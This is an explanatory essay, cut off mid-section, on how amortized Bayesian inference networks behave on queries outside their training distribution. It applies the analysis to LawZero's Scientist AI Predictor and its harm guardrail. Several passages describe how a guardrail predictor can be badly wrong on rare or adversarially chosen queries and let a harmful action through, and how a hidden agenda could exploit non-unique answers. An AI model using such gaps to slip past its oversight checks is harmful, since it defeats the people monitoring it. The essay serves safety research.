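# How amortized inference networks answer queries outside their training distribution

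## Amortized inference and the ways a query can be unfamiliar

Amortized inference is a method of approximate Bayesian statistics in which a neural network, trained once on a large number of questions, returns a probability for each new question in a single pass. Older methods repeat the whole computation for each question. The name comes from accounting, because the heavy computation of training is spread over all the questions that follow. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, credit the idea to a 2014 paper by Gershman and Goodman. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a guide for practitioners, lists particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience among the fields where networks trained on simulations have contributed to discoveries.

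Yoshua Bengio's *AI Scientists* also applied the method to AI safety. It proposed large networks that estimate the Bayesian probability that an action would cause major harm, so that a system can reject actions whose probability is above a threshold. He wrote that such networks are guaranteed to converge toward the Bayesian answers as they are made larger and trained for longer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later design from the research organisation LawZero, requires a training objective whose only minimizer is the exact Bayesian answer. This uniqueness can rule out a hidden goal in a fully trained predictor only on questions where the objective settles the answer. Training seldom gives good coverage of the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether an untried action would cause a catastrophe.

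### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose 90% of the coins in a bag are fair and 10% are biased to land heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses it three times and gets three heads. How probable is it that the coin is biased?

The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the tosses. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products (here 0.1637) to give the posterior.

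| Coin | Prior | Likelihood of three heads | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.9 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.1125 | 0.687 |
| Biased | 0.1 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.0512 | 0.313 |

So three heads raise the probability of a biased coin from 10% to about 31%. That figure is correct for the bag as described, but it may mislead if the description is wrong, even though the arithmetic is right. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) explain that the validity of a posterior depends on how well the prior and likelihood match the source of the data.

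A query pairs evidence x, such as "three heads", with a target y, such as "the coin is biased". The correct response is the posterior probability of y given x.

### Computing afresh, or training once

The sum is easy to compute with two hypotheses, but a scientific model may have hundreds of continuous unknowns, and then nobody can list all the hypotheses and add up their products.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the sum. The algorithm starts at one hypothesis, proposes a nearby one, and compares prior times likelihood at the two points. If proposals are symmetric, it always moves when the new value is higher, and when the value is lower it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old. The sum cancels out of this ratio. Over a long run, the algorithm visits each region of hypotheses in proportion to its posterior probability. In variational fitting, the analyst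 picks a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and an optimizer adjusts the centre and width until the curve is as close as possible to the posterior for this particular x. Both methods have to be run again for new evidence.

Blechschmidt, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, timed MCMC and an amortized network on the task of reconstructing an unknown field in a diffusion equation from 256 noisy measurements. One MCMC chain of 21 million steps took about 42 minutes on an ordinary processor. For the network, simulating the training data took about 2 minutes and training took about 14 minutes on a graphics card. Drawing a million approximate samples then took 15 seconds. Because the hardware differed, only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. Each further observation requires another chain with MCMC but only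 a few seconds with the network. However, the network lacks MCMC's guarantee that a long enough run converges to the right posterior for the observation at hand.

### The training loop

A network for the coin problem, with twenty tosses as evidence, would learn as follows.

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior: a biased coin with probability 0.1, otherwise a fair one.
2. Simulate data from it: toss that coin twenty times.
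3. Feed the tosses to the network, which outputs a number q, its probability that the coin is biased.
4. Score the output by log loss: −ln q if the coin was in fact biased, −ln(1 − q) if it was fair.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then go back to the first step.

The loss alone pushes q toward the posterior, which this loop never computes. For example, when the posterior is 0.313, as it was for the three heads, an output of 0.313 has an average loss of 0.62 over many repetitions, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.79 for an output of 0.1. The objective is strictly proper, meaning that the posterior has a lower average loss than any other output.

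*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for this kind of training, gives the general objective as an average of such a score over pairs of parameters and data drawn from the model. When the network outputs a whole distribution over the parameters, the procedure is called neural posterior estimation. If the simulator is fast, the library generates fresh data for every training step, so no simulated dataset occurs twice and the network has no fixed set of examples to memorize. However, this does not help the network with data that the simulator almost never generates.

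### Which queries carry weight

The training query distribution, π, is the distribution from which training samples queries, so it determines how much each query counts in the loss. The deployment query distribution, λ, is the distribution of queries that users give the finished network. The support of a distribution is the set of queries with positive probability, or positive density in the continuous case. A network with a low average loss under π may still have a high one under λ if the two distributions concentrate on different queries.

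The prior and π are separate choices, even though the loop above draws its hypotheses from the prior. The prior and the likelihood determine the right answer to a query, while the designer chooses which queries the network trains on. For example, *Don't Cut Corners* (2026) draws training parameters from a distribution wider than the prior and multiplies each term of the loss by the ratio of the two densities, which leaves the target posterior unchanged.

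Bayes' rule therefore has no term for π, so how often a query appeared in training does not affect its posterior. As Bengio and colleagues note, the posterior is uniquely defined whenever the query's evidence, together with the data already observed, has positive prior probability. If the network's output for such a query is wrong, the error comes from the network rather than from Bayes' rule.

### Where the error comes from

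The standard way of dividing that fault comes from work on variational autoencoders, image models that describe each picture by a few hidden variables and use an amortized network, the encoder, to infer them. Write p for the exact posterior, q for the network's output, and q* for the best distribution available for this input within the chosen family. KL(q‖p) is a measure of how far q lies from p, and it is zero only when they coincide. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total error like this:

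KL(q‖p) = KL(q*‖p) + [KL(q‖p) − KL(q*‖p)]

KL(q*‖p) is the approximation gap, the error that remains even with the best approximation in the family. For example, if the posterior has two peaks and the family contains only single bell curves, no curve in the family can match it. The bracketed term is the amortization gap, the accuracy lost by using one shared network for every query instead of fitting the same kind of approximation to each query separately. In the coin problem, the network can output any probability, so the approximation gap is zero and the amortization gap is the whole error.

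Part of the bracket is present even on familiar inputs, because the network has limited capacity and training stops short of the optimum. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) describes the typical result of training as only "satisficing", with systematic departures from the exact posterior.

A further part appears only on inputs absent from training. In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) isolated this part by assuming a network that is already optimal on its training inputs, so that whatever the bracket contains on new inputs is a failure to generalize. They trained a variational autoencoder on images of handwritten digits for 1,000 passes through the data, and its score on held-out digits got steadily worse. When they froze the rest of the model and refitted only the encoder to the held-out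 digits, nearly all of the deterioration disappeared, which showed that the encoder had overfitted. They point out that a richer family of distributions does not fix this, because it improves the fit on training inputs without specifically improving it on new ones.

A bigger network doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder shrank the amortization gap on training images, but *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) reports that a larger encoder did worse on unseen ones. The unseen images in these experiments came from the same source as the training images, so λ and π were the same distribution, and the network's task is harder when they differ.

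### Four kinds of unfamiliar query

A deployment query can be unfamiliar because its evidence is rare, because the simulator cannot produce that evidence, because training never paired that evidence with that target, or because someone picked it to make the network fail.

Twenty tails in a row is rare evidence. A fair coin produces it about once in a million attempts and the biased coin almost never does, so a training run of a million sequences would probably contain it once or not at all. The posterior probability that the coin is biased is still well defined, at about 1.2 in a billion. A network that output 90% instead would add roughly two millionths to its average loss, which is too little to show up in training.

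Blechschmidt and colleagues ran into the same problem in the diffusion task. They tested four unknown fields, including a sine wave whose measurements were further from the typical training observation than all but 0.12% of the two million training observations. They used an exact acceptance test, which passes more of a network's samples the closer they are to the true posterior. With the largest network, under 5% of samples passed for the sine wave and between 40% and 52% for the other three fields. Changes to the network's design raised the rate by 9 to 40 percentage points for the other fields but by at most 4 for the sine wave, which suggests that the network lacked training data there rather than capacity. The rate depended on how typical the measurements were, not on whether the prior would generate the field. The prior would generate neither the sine wave nor a field with sharp steps,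 but the stepped field happened to produce very ordinary measurements and had the highest rate of all. The study's heading for this part describes the sine wave as "outside the training support". Strictly it lies inside, since Gaussian noise gives every possible measurement some density, but it is so far out in the tail that the distinction made little practical difference.

Evidence that the simulator cannot produce falls into two cases. In the first, the model itself gives the evidence probability zero, as the model of the bag does for a coin that lands on its edge. Bayes' rule would then divide by zero, so no posterior exists. In the second, the model allows the evidence but the training generator leaves it out. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) tested its network on problem sizes beyond the training range, where the exact posterior exists and an MCMC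 method can approximate it. With larger datasets than in training, the network took 0.02 seconds against 95 seconds for MCMC, and its error was about ten times as large. The speed is part of the danger, since the network answers unfamiliar queries as quickly as familiar ones. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that its own approximation is valid only over the support of the training simulator.

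Real data usually fall somewhere between these situations. A mismatch between real and simulated observations is called a simulation gap. According to *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026), it can put an observation in the extreme tail of what the simulator generates, where the network has to extrapolate. MCMC also gives a wrong result when the model is wrong, but *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes that result as interpretable, since it is the setting of the faulty model that comes closest to the truth. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that a network can deviate even from this result, until its output no longer corresponds to any coherent Bayesian update of the model.

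A query can also be new when its evidence and its target are each familiar but were never paired in training. Suppose the training queries included "is the coin biased?" after up to twenty tosses, but "will the next toss land heads?" only after two tosses or fewer. A user now reports three heads and asks about the next toss. From the table above, the correct probability is 0.313 × 0.8 + 0.687 × 0.5, or about 59%, but the network was never trained to connect that evidence with that target. The LawZero design creates many more such cases because any statement, or any logical combination of statements, can serve as evidence or as target, up to a limit on length. A thousand statements already make a million ordered pairs. Bengio and colleagues expect their predictor to handle queries it has never seen, because the same language names everything it reasons about.

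In all these cases the unfamiliar query arrives by accident, but an adversary can search for one deliberately. The posterior for twenty tosses depends only on the number of heads, and with ten heads the probability that the coin is biased is 0.13%. But 184,756 different sequences contain exactly ten heads, and a network that processes the tosses in order may give each of them a slightly different answer. Its average error over these sequences can be tiny while its error on one of them is large, and an attacker who can query the network freely will try them all and submit the one with the large error. The Deep Sets architecture, which Shreshtth and colleagues describe, would help because it encodes each toss separately and adds up the codes. Every sequence with ten heads then gets the same answer, and the attacker can vary only the number of heads.

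## What a training objective fixes where no training query falls

π sets each query's weight in the loss, so a query that π never produces adds nothing, and a very rare one adds almost nothing. A short calculation shows how much freedom this leaves the network.

### The excess loss is an average of divergences

Hold the target fixed, say "the coin is biased", so that the evidence x identifies the query and π(x) is its weight in training. Write p for the posterior probability at x and q for the network's answer. The target turns out true at the rate p, so the expected log loss at x is

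−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the only minimum is at q = p. Subtracting the loss at the minimum from the loss at q leaves

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that measured the amortization gap, except that log loss puts p and q in the opposite order. In either order it is zero only when the two agree. After three heads, for example, an answer of 0.5 instead of 0.313 has a divergence of about 0.07. Averaging over all training queries gives the excess loss, the amount by which the network falls short of the best possible predictor:

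excess loss = Σ π(x) KL(p(x)‖q(x))

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* for prior-fitted networks, which are transformers that take a whole dataset as evidence and predict a missing value. No term in the sum can be negative, so the excess loss is zero exactly when p and q agree at every x with π(x) > 0. In the continuous case, the sum becomes an integral and p and q must agree π-almost everywhere, meaning that the queries where they differ have total probability zero under π.

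Where π(x) = 0, the term for x is zero whatever the network answers. The objective therefore has a unique optimal set of answers on the support of π, and every predictor that gives those answers is equally optimal, whatever it outputs elsewhere. For example, the network trained on "will the next toss land heads?" saw that query only after two tosses or fewer. After three heads, the right answer is 59%, but a network that outputs 59% there has the same training loss as one that outputs 1%, provided they agree on the training queries. If a thousand queries have zero weight, the objective leaves a thousand answers undetermined, unless training also enforces consistency between queries, which ties some answers to others.

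Choosing another loss function doesn't remove this freedom. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a theorem stating that a loss is strictly proper exactly when its average is lowest only for predictors that match the true conditional probabilities "almost surely" under the distribution of the evidence. Log loss and the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, are both strictly proper. The distribution of the evidence here is π, so no strictly proper loss constrains a predictor's answers to queries outside the support of π.

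### Impossible evidence and untrained queries

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals. To guard against hidden goals, they call it critical that each query have only one valid probability. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden agentic process could choose among them to influence events.

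They do allow for an exception when evidence has probability zero, because there is then no posterior and any answer satisfies the objective. They propose excluding inconsistent questions and having the guardrail, the predictor that screens actions for harm, also reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable.

This screen catches evidence that is impossible or nearly so under the prior, but not queries that have zero weight under π. Three heads in a row has a probability of about 16%, so a question about the toss that follows would pass any reasonable screen. If π gives that question zero weight, the network can still answer 1% without increasing its training loss.

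### Thin coverage

Zero coverage is the extreme case. Where coverage is thin, the objective gives errors a small positive weight, and they disappear at the exact optimum. Real training stops short of that optimum, so it matters how close training must get to make these errors small.

Let ε be the network's excess loss. No single term in the sum can be larger than the total, so π(x) KL(p‖q) ≤ ε, and therefore

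KL(p‖q) ≤ ε/π(x)

Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a difference between probabilities. For a yes-or-no target it gives 2(p − q)² ≤ KL(p‖q), and so

|p − q| ≤ √(ε/(2π(x)))

With ε = 0.0001, a very small excess loss, the guarantee depends on the weight as follows.

| Training weight π(x) | Largest possible divergence | Largest probability error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
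| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | no constraint |

In the last row the formula gives an error of about 7, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound no longer limits the probability error once π(x) falls to ε/2, which here is one query in 20,000. These figures are worst cases, because they assume that all of the network's excess loss comes from a single query. A network may still be accurate on a query this rare, but for some reason other than its low average loss.

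Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of serious harm is above 1%. For some untried action the posterior probability of harm is 0.3, but the network reports 0.001, so the guardrail lets the action through. The divergence is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.001) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.999) ≈ 1.46 nats

Suppose a network's answer to one query has an excess loss of about 1.5 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the query has a training weight of 0.00001, this error adds about 0.000015 to the average loss. A network with an average excess loss of 0.0001 could therefore make six such errors. Even one would be hard to detect from the average loss. If the loss on individual queries has a standard deviation of 0.5, an evaluator would need about a billion test queries to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.000015. To guarantee an error in probability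 below 0.05 on this one query, training would have to reach an average excess loss of 0.00000005, which is 2,000 times lower than 0.0001.

Experiments suggest that errors are concentrated where training examples are sparse. Hülskamp and colleagues trained prior-fitted networks on synthetic tables and compared their predictions with a reference computed from 24 MCMC chains per task. The predictions were close to the reference, and the small gaps depended mostly on how probable each dataset was under the training distribution. The gaps appeared at small dataset sizes when training drew sizes uniformly, and at large ones when it drew them log-uniformly. (For sizes from 1 to 1,000, a uniform draw gives ten rows or fewer 1% of the time, and a log-uniform draw does so about a third of the time.) This is good evidence that coverage matters separately from difficulty, because changing the size distribution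 changed where the gaps appeared. However, the gaps were small, and the evidence comes from only one kind of labelling rule.

The diffusion-equation network's failure on the sine wave suggests the same conclusion. Blechschmidt and colleagues saw the same failure when they changed the physical process that turns the unknown field into measurements. They also cite earlier work on gravitational waves that reported a similar loss of efficiency on unfamiliar observations.

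### When users ask different questions

The bounds so far concern one query at a time. A user may care more about the average error over the deployment query distribution λ. Multiplying and dividing by π(x) gives

Σ λ(x) KL(p‖q) = Σ π(x) · [λ(x)/π(x)] · KL(p‖q) ≤ max(λ/π) · ε

so the deployment error is at most the largest ratio of λ to π times the training error. The equality is a standard one, which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) states for losses in general. If no query is more than twenty times as common in use as in training, an excess loss of 0.0001 can grow to at most 0.002.

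The ratio could be much larger in the guardrail example. If the query about the untried action makes up 1% of deployment queries, its ratio is 1,000. That query alone then adds 0.0146 to the deployment error, nearly 150 times the network's total excess loss in training.

The ratio is infinite, and the bound is vacuous, whenever users ask a query that has zero weight in training. With continuous evidence, the ratio can be unbounded even if the two distributions have the same support. Let π and λ be normal distributions with the same mean, and let λ have twice the standard deviation. λ is already about 5,900 times as dense as π at five of π's standard deviations from the mean, and the ratio grows without limit farther out. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded, or unbounded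 but known exactly.

An infinite ratio removes the guarantee, but the network may still answer well. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) shows that a predictor fitted to one distribution can remain nearly optimal on another if the ratio grows slowly enough in the tails, though this doesn't hold in general. The inequality also has an exact version. If every deployment query has some training weight, the deployment error equals ε plus the covariance, under π, between the ratio λ/π and the divergence. A mismatch between λ and π therefore raises the error only if users favour the queries that the network gets wrong. Hülskamp and colleagues find a similar covariance in their decomposition, where the tasks also change between training and use. They keep a separate term for tasks that the prior cannot generate. This term can have either sign, because a network sometimes generalizes well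 beyond its prior, and they call measuring it an open problem.

### Giving every query some weight

If the minimizer is not unique because some queries have zero weight, a designer could give every query a positive weight. For a countable family of queries, this works mathematically, because deviating from the posterior on any query raises the loss, so the posterior is the only minimizer.

With an excess loss of ε = 0.0001, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only for queries with a weight of at least 0.005. The weights must add up to 1, so at most 200 queries can meet that threshold, however the designer spreads the weight. There are 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000. To guarantee an error below 0.1 on each of them, with equal weights, training would need to reach an excess loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁸².

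A low average loss limits the total weight of queries with large errors. With ε = 0.0001, the queries whose error exceeds 0.1 have a combined weight of at most 0.5% under π. This may be enough for a weather forecaster, but it is much less reassuring for a guardrail, because 0.5% of 10⁸⁰ queries is 5 × 10⁷⁷, and one badly wrong answer may be enough to let a catastrophic action through.

Reserving a fixed total weight for important queries helps less the more of them there are, because the weight is divided among them. In the LawZero design, Bengio and colleagues require a minimum total weight for safety queries. If that minimum is 0.1 and is spread evenly over ten million queries, each query gets a weight of 0.00000001.

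Positive weight also guarantees that the answer to each query converges to its posterior as training continues and ε goes to zero. But the queries converge at different rates, and in a large family there may be no practical amount of training after which all the answers are close to their posteriors. Convergence statements in applied work have similar conditions. For example, *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* cites the result that its trained network approaches the exact posterior as the number of simulations goes to infinity, if the network is expressive enough.

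### Whether architecture, smoothness and simplicity fill the gap

The architecture restricts which functions a network can represent, and training tends to find smooth ones, so a real network's answers to queries outside its training distribution aren't random. Simple patterns usually continue beyond the training queries, so these answers can be exactly right.

Suppose a network counts the heads in twenty tosses, multiplies the count by one number, adds another, and treats the result as the log-odds that the coin is biased. This form is exactly right for the original bag, because replacing a tail with a head always multiplies the odds by four. Training on sequences with 10 heads and with 12 heads determines both numbers, so the network also gives the exact posterior for the nineteen counts absent from training.

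In a second bag, one coin in every thousand is two-headed and takes the place of a fair one. The query is still whether the coin is the kind that lands heads 80% of the time, and training covers every count from 0 to 19 heads but leaves out twenty. A single tail rules out the two-headed coin, so the simple form is still exact on all the training queries and the excess loss is zero. For twenty heads the network answers 99.9%, but the right answer is 54%, because the coin is almost as likely to be two-headed. The network has the same architecture for both bags and fits the training queries perfectly in both cases. Whether it is right on the missing query depends on whether the pattern in the training queries holds there too.

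Adding a penalty for roughness or complexity to the loss may well make the optimum unique again, but outside the training support that optimum would be the smoothest or simplest continuation of the trained answers. For the bag with two-headed coins, the answer would plausibly be 99.9% again.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists this implicit preference among equally good fits as a separate question in deep learning research. Such preferences can be useful. TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables, was trained on datasets of at most 1,023 rows, yet its predictions keep improving on larger ones. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, suggests that the architecture or what the network learned from its prior may explain this. He shows that random error shrinks with more data if each row's influence shrinks fast enough, while systematic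 bias can vanish only if the network relies mainly on rows close to the one it is predicting. The transformer design ensures only the reduction in random error. So a network can improve beyond its training range without approximating the posterior there, and Nagler sees no reason to expect it to behave like the posterior of any prior at those sizes.

The preference also depends partly on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that predictors from the same training pipeline, with equally good results on held-out data, could behave very differently in deployment. Its examples include medical imaging, language processing and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains that a loss measured on one distribution by definition leaves performance on a different one underspecified, so arbitrary and random factors influence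 the outcome.

Those two papers study predictors in general, but Hülskamp and colleagues found something similar in amortized networks. Networks that differed only in random seed and training data continued to disagree as the models got larger, and they expect the disagreement to grow as queries move away from the support. Agreement would not show that the networks are right, because they would also agree perfectly if every seed led to the same wrong answer, such as 99.9% for twenty heads. The average error of several networks is the error of their combined prediction plus a part that comes from their differences, and comparing the networks reveals only the second part.

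In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reason that a theory of the world containing a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe, and that ten extra bits cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. This simplicity penalty applies to the theories that the posterior averages over, so it affects the right answer to a query, but it doesn't determine which answer the network gives on a query it never trained on. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that the network's computing budget is limited and that any scheming would make its predictions less precise somewhere else. They add that the threat needs more research.

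The budget argument has some force against elaborate plans, at least if the lost precision affects queries weighted heavily enough to noticeably change the loss. It is much weaker against ordinary errors. Reporting a 0.1% chance of harm for every unfamiliar action takes very few bits to describe and almost no computation, and the exact posterior for those actions is likely to be far more complicated.

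## LawZero's Scientist AI Predictor: what is proved and what is assumed

LawZero's design needs a network to be right about actions that nobody has tried, and a low average loss guarantees little about its answers to such queries. Bengio and his co-authors have argued twice that the network should be safe anyway. The 2025 proposal relies on the training objective having a single optimum. The 2026 preprint keeps that idea, states its assumptions formally and adds a separate argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network.

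### The 2025 claim of a single optimum

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues uses two networks. A world model generates theories that explain the observed data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Training compares each network's output with a target that a computer can evaluate piece by piece. For a single theory, the target is prior times likelihood. If the loss is exactly zero, the output probabilities equal the posterior, and this solution is unique except for queries with impossible evidence.

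They conclude that only computing power limits the inference machine's accuracy, because the world model can supply unlimited synthetic examples. More compute should therefore bring the network closer to the one right answer, whereas they describe language models as becoming more prone to deception as training compute grows.

However, zero loss on the theories and queries that training generates doesn't show that the network is right about others. The researchers concede a version of this problem, comparing training to finding every mountain on a map blind, with only an altimeter. Each mountain is a group of theories with high posterior probability, and the searcher can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. Their partial remedy is to supply the network with all existing human theories. The search then includes every theory scientists already have, but it may still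 miss a better one.

This matters for safety if the missing theory predicts harm. Suppose two theories are equally likely given the data. One predicts that an action is harmless, and the other gives it a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The posterior probability of disaster is 30%, but a network that never found the second theory outputs 0%.

### The Predictor, the Explainer and the guardrail

The preprint (version of 14 July 2026) sets requirements for a system but does not report a trained one. Bengio and colleagues start from a dataset of statements that are each true or false. A preprocessing step turns most text into records that someone said something, for example "the manufacturer wrote that compound C is safe". Only direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven results enter as plain facts. The Predictor is a network that estimates the posterior probability of a query's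 target, given the query's evidence and the whole dataset.

A second network, the Explainer, proposes unstated facts that bear on the query. The Predictor estimates the probability of each proposed fact, and the system averages over the possibilities. If the evidence includes someone's claim, one of the facts the Explainer proposes must be that the claim is true.

Suppose the query is whether a food containing compound C will harm anyone, and the evidence is the manufacturer's statement. The Explainer proposes "compound C is toxic", and the Predictor assigns that claim a probability of 20%. It assigns harm a probability of 90% if the compound is toxic and 1% if it isn't. The overall probability of harm is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 18.8%. In training, the same step teaches the Predictor about facts that nobody observed directly.

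All three numbers come from the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation and "not an independent source of truth". If compound C is unlike anything in training and the Predictor estimates its toxicity at 0.2%, the combined answer falls to 1.2%. Splitting up a query therefore helps only when the Predictor answers the smaller questions more accurately than the original one.

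The guardrail also uses the Predictor. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail obtains two estimates of the probability of harm, one if the system releases the answer and one if it withholds it. If release would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, the system withholds the answer. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% increases the log-odds by 1.1, so a guardrail with α = 1 blocks the release. If the Predictor had estimated 2% instead of 3%, the increase would have been 0.7 and the guardrail would have allowed the release.

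Estimating harm under each supposition also helps with self-fulfilling forecasts. A published forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, so forecasts of 5% and 90% might both turn out to be accurate if released. If the Predictor chose between them, a hidden goal could influence the choice. In the preprint, the Predictor estimates only what would happen if the system released a given number, which has one posterior answer. The scaffold, a separate program that people can audit, then chooses which number to release.

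Finally, training must never reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the preprint, describes it as the core of the safety case.

### Which statements have proofs

In the preprint, a "theorem" or "proposition" is a result that follows deductively from stated premises. An "assumption" or "claim" is a statement with only informal support, and a "requirement" is a condition that the system must meet.

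| Item | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement 3.34 | The posterior is the only minimizer of the training objective | Condition on the design |
| Assumption 4.13 | Answers converge to the posterior on nearly all deployment queries | Assumed |
| Proposition 4.14 | Overconfident answers become rare among deployment queries | Proved from Assumption 4.13 |
| Requirement 5.17 | Safety queries have a minimum total weight in training | Condition on the design |
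| Requirement 5.23 | Training multiplies the share of dangerous Predictors by no more than a fixed factor | Condition on training, with informal support |
| Theorem 5.26 | The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two quantities | Proved from Requirement 5.23 |

### Where coverage enters

Under Requirement 3.34, the objective must be zero if the Predictor gives the exact posterior for every query in a fixed family, and positive otherwise. Under Requirement 5.17, the objective is an average of the losses on individual queries, weighted by π. Both can hold only if π gives every query a positive weight, or if the losses on some queries also constrain the answers to others. So Requirement 3.34 implies coverage of the whole family, although the preprint's only explicit coverage condition concerns safety queries. Because the family is so large, most queries can have only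 a tiny weight.

Assumption 4.13 states that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers come within a shrinking tolerance of the posterior for a share of deployment queries approaching 100%, where λ is the distribution of those queries. This would follow from Requirement 3.34 if training drove the objective to zero, because every answer would then converge to the posterior. The assumption is needed because a real network has limited capacity and training time, so the objective may never reach zero.

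Proposition 4.14 states that the share of deployment queries on which the Predictor fails at epistemic caution goes to zero. Bengio and colleagues use "epistemic caution" to mean avoiding confidence that the posterior doesn't share. They define a failure relative to a level ρ. With ρ = 0.1, an answer is a failure if it is below 5% when the posterior is above 10%, or above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. For example, a guardrail fails if it reports a 0.1% risk for an action with a 30% risk.

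The proof starts from the fact that in every failure, the answer differs from the posterior by more than 5 percentage points. Assumption 4.13 implies that the share of deployment queries with differences this large goes to zero, so the share of failures does too. The proof is valid, but it assumes accuracy on deployment queries to show caution on them.

According to Remark 4.15, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment reaches conditions nobody had tested. An untried and dangerous action is a good example of such conditions. If the Predictor is overconfident on one deployment query in a million and handles ten million queries a day, it will make about ten such errors a day, and the proposition doesn't rule out that all ten are about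 harm.

Training may also cover the form of the query poorly. The guardrail's query has to be about harm as a plain fact, but outside mathematics and science most training records are only reports of what people said. Bengio and colleagues raise the objection that the factual form may not generalize to subjects where training seldom used it. They reply that the Explainer's rule about claims forces the Predictor to estimate whether each claim is true, which trains it on the factual form in every subject where people make claims. They acknowledge that this needs experimental confirmation.

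### A minimum weight for safety queries

Requirement 5.17 gives the safety queries, which the guardrail relies on, a total training weight of at least τ. If τ is 0.01 and training spreads that weight evenly over a million safety queries, each query has a weight of 0.00000001. That is too little for an average excess loss of 0.0001 to constrain any single answer.

The minimum does limit the excess loss averaged over the safety queries to ε/τ, which is 0.01 nats here. The typical error (the root mean square) is therefore at most about 7 percentage points. Without any minimum, even this average would be unconstrained.

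But an average of 0.01 nats still allows serious mistakes. Reporting 0.1% for a risk of 30% adds 1.46 nats of excess loss, so about 6,800 of the million queries could have errors that bad if the rest were exact. Increasing τ reduces that number only in inverse proportion. Even if training consisted entirely of safety queries, the same excess loss would allow 68 such errors. A designer could also satisfy the requirement by putting nearly all of τ on familiar harms, because the requirement constrains only the total.

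### Whether generalization becomes optimization

Bengio and colleagues argue that their framework turns the problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem. In ordinary supervised learning, the right answers come from a limited supply of labelled examples. In their framework, the prior and the dataset determine a posterior that gives the right answer to every query, including those users will ask later. The Predictor therefore needs more computation but no more data to approach this posterior. The safety analysis also uses the same posterior to assess how much harm a deployed system would cause.

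If the data are too scarce to settle a question, the posterior already reflects that uncertainty, and the designer can generate new training queries without waiting for new observations.

However, the optimizer works only on the queries that training samples. If training covers a trillion distinct queries, that is one in 10⁶⁸ of the 10⁸⁰ twenty-word strings counted earlier. The answers to all the others depend on how the network generalizes from the sample. The generalization problem therefore remains, and more computation solves it only if the network happens to extend the right pattern. Bengio and colleagues describe a single pass through a network as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution", which is why they add the Explainer.

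Even with perfect optimization, the posterior itself might not assign the danger a high probability. The preprint assumes that every future event shares its causal mechanism with something in the past. For example, a new virus would spread by mechanisms that also govern known ones. Past evidence can then inform predictions about new cases, but the data may still contain too little about the relevant mechanism. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the data are sufficient as a separate question that their theorems don't settle.

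### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It doesn't require the Predictor to be accurate on every query.

The designer first chooses a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen threshold, compared with a system that never answers. The next step is to group all possible Predictors into loss bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same value of the training objective. Two quantities then matter:

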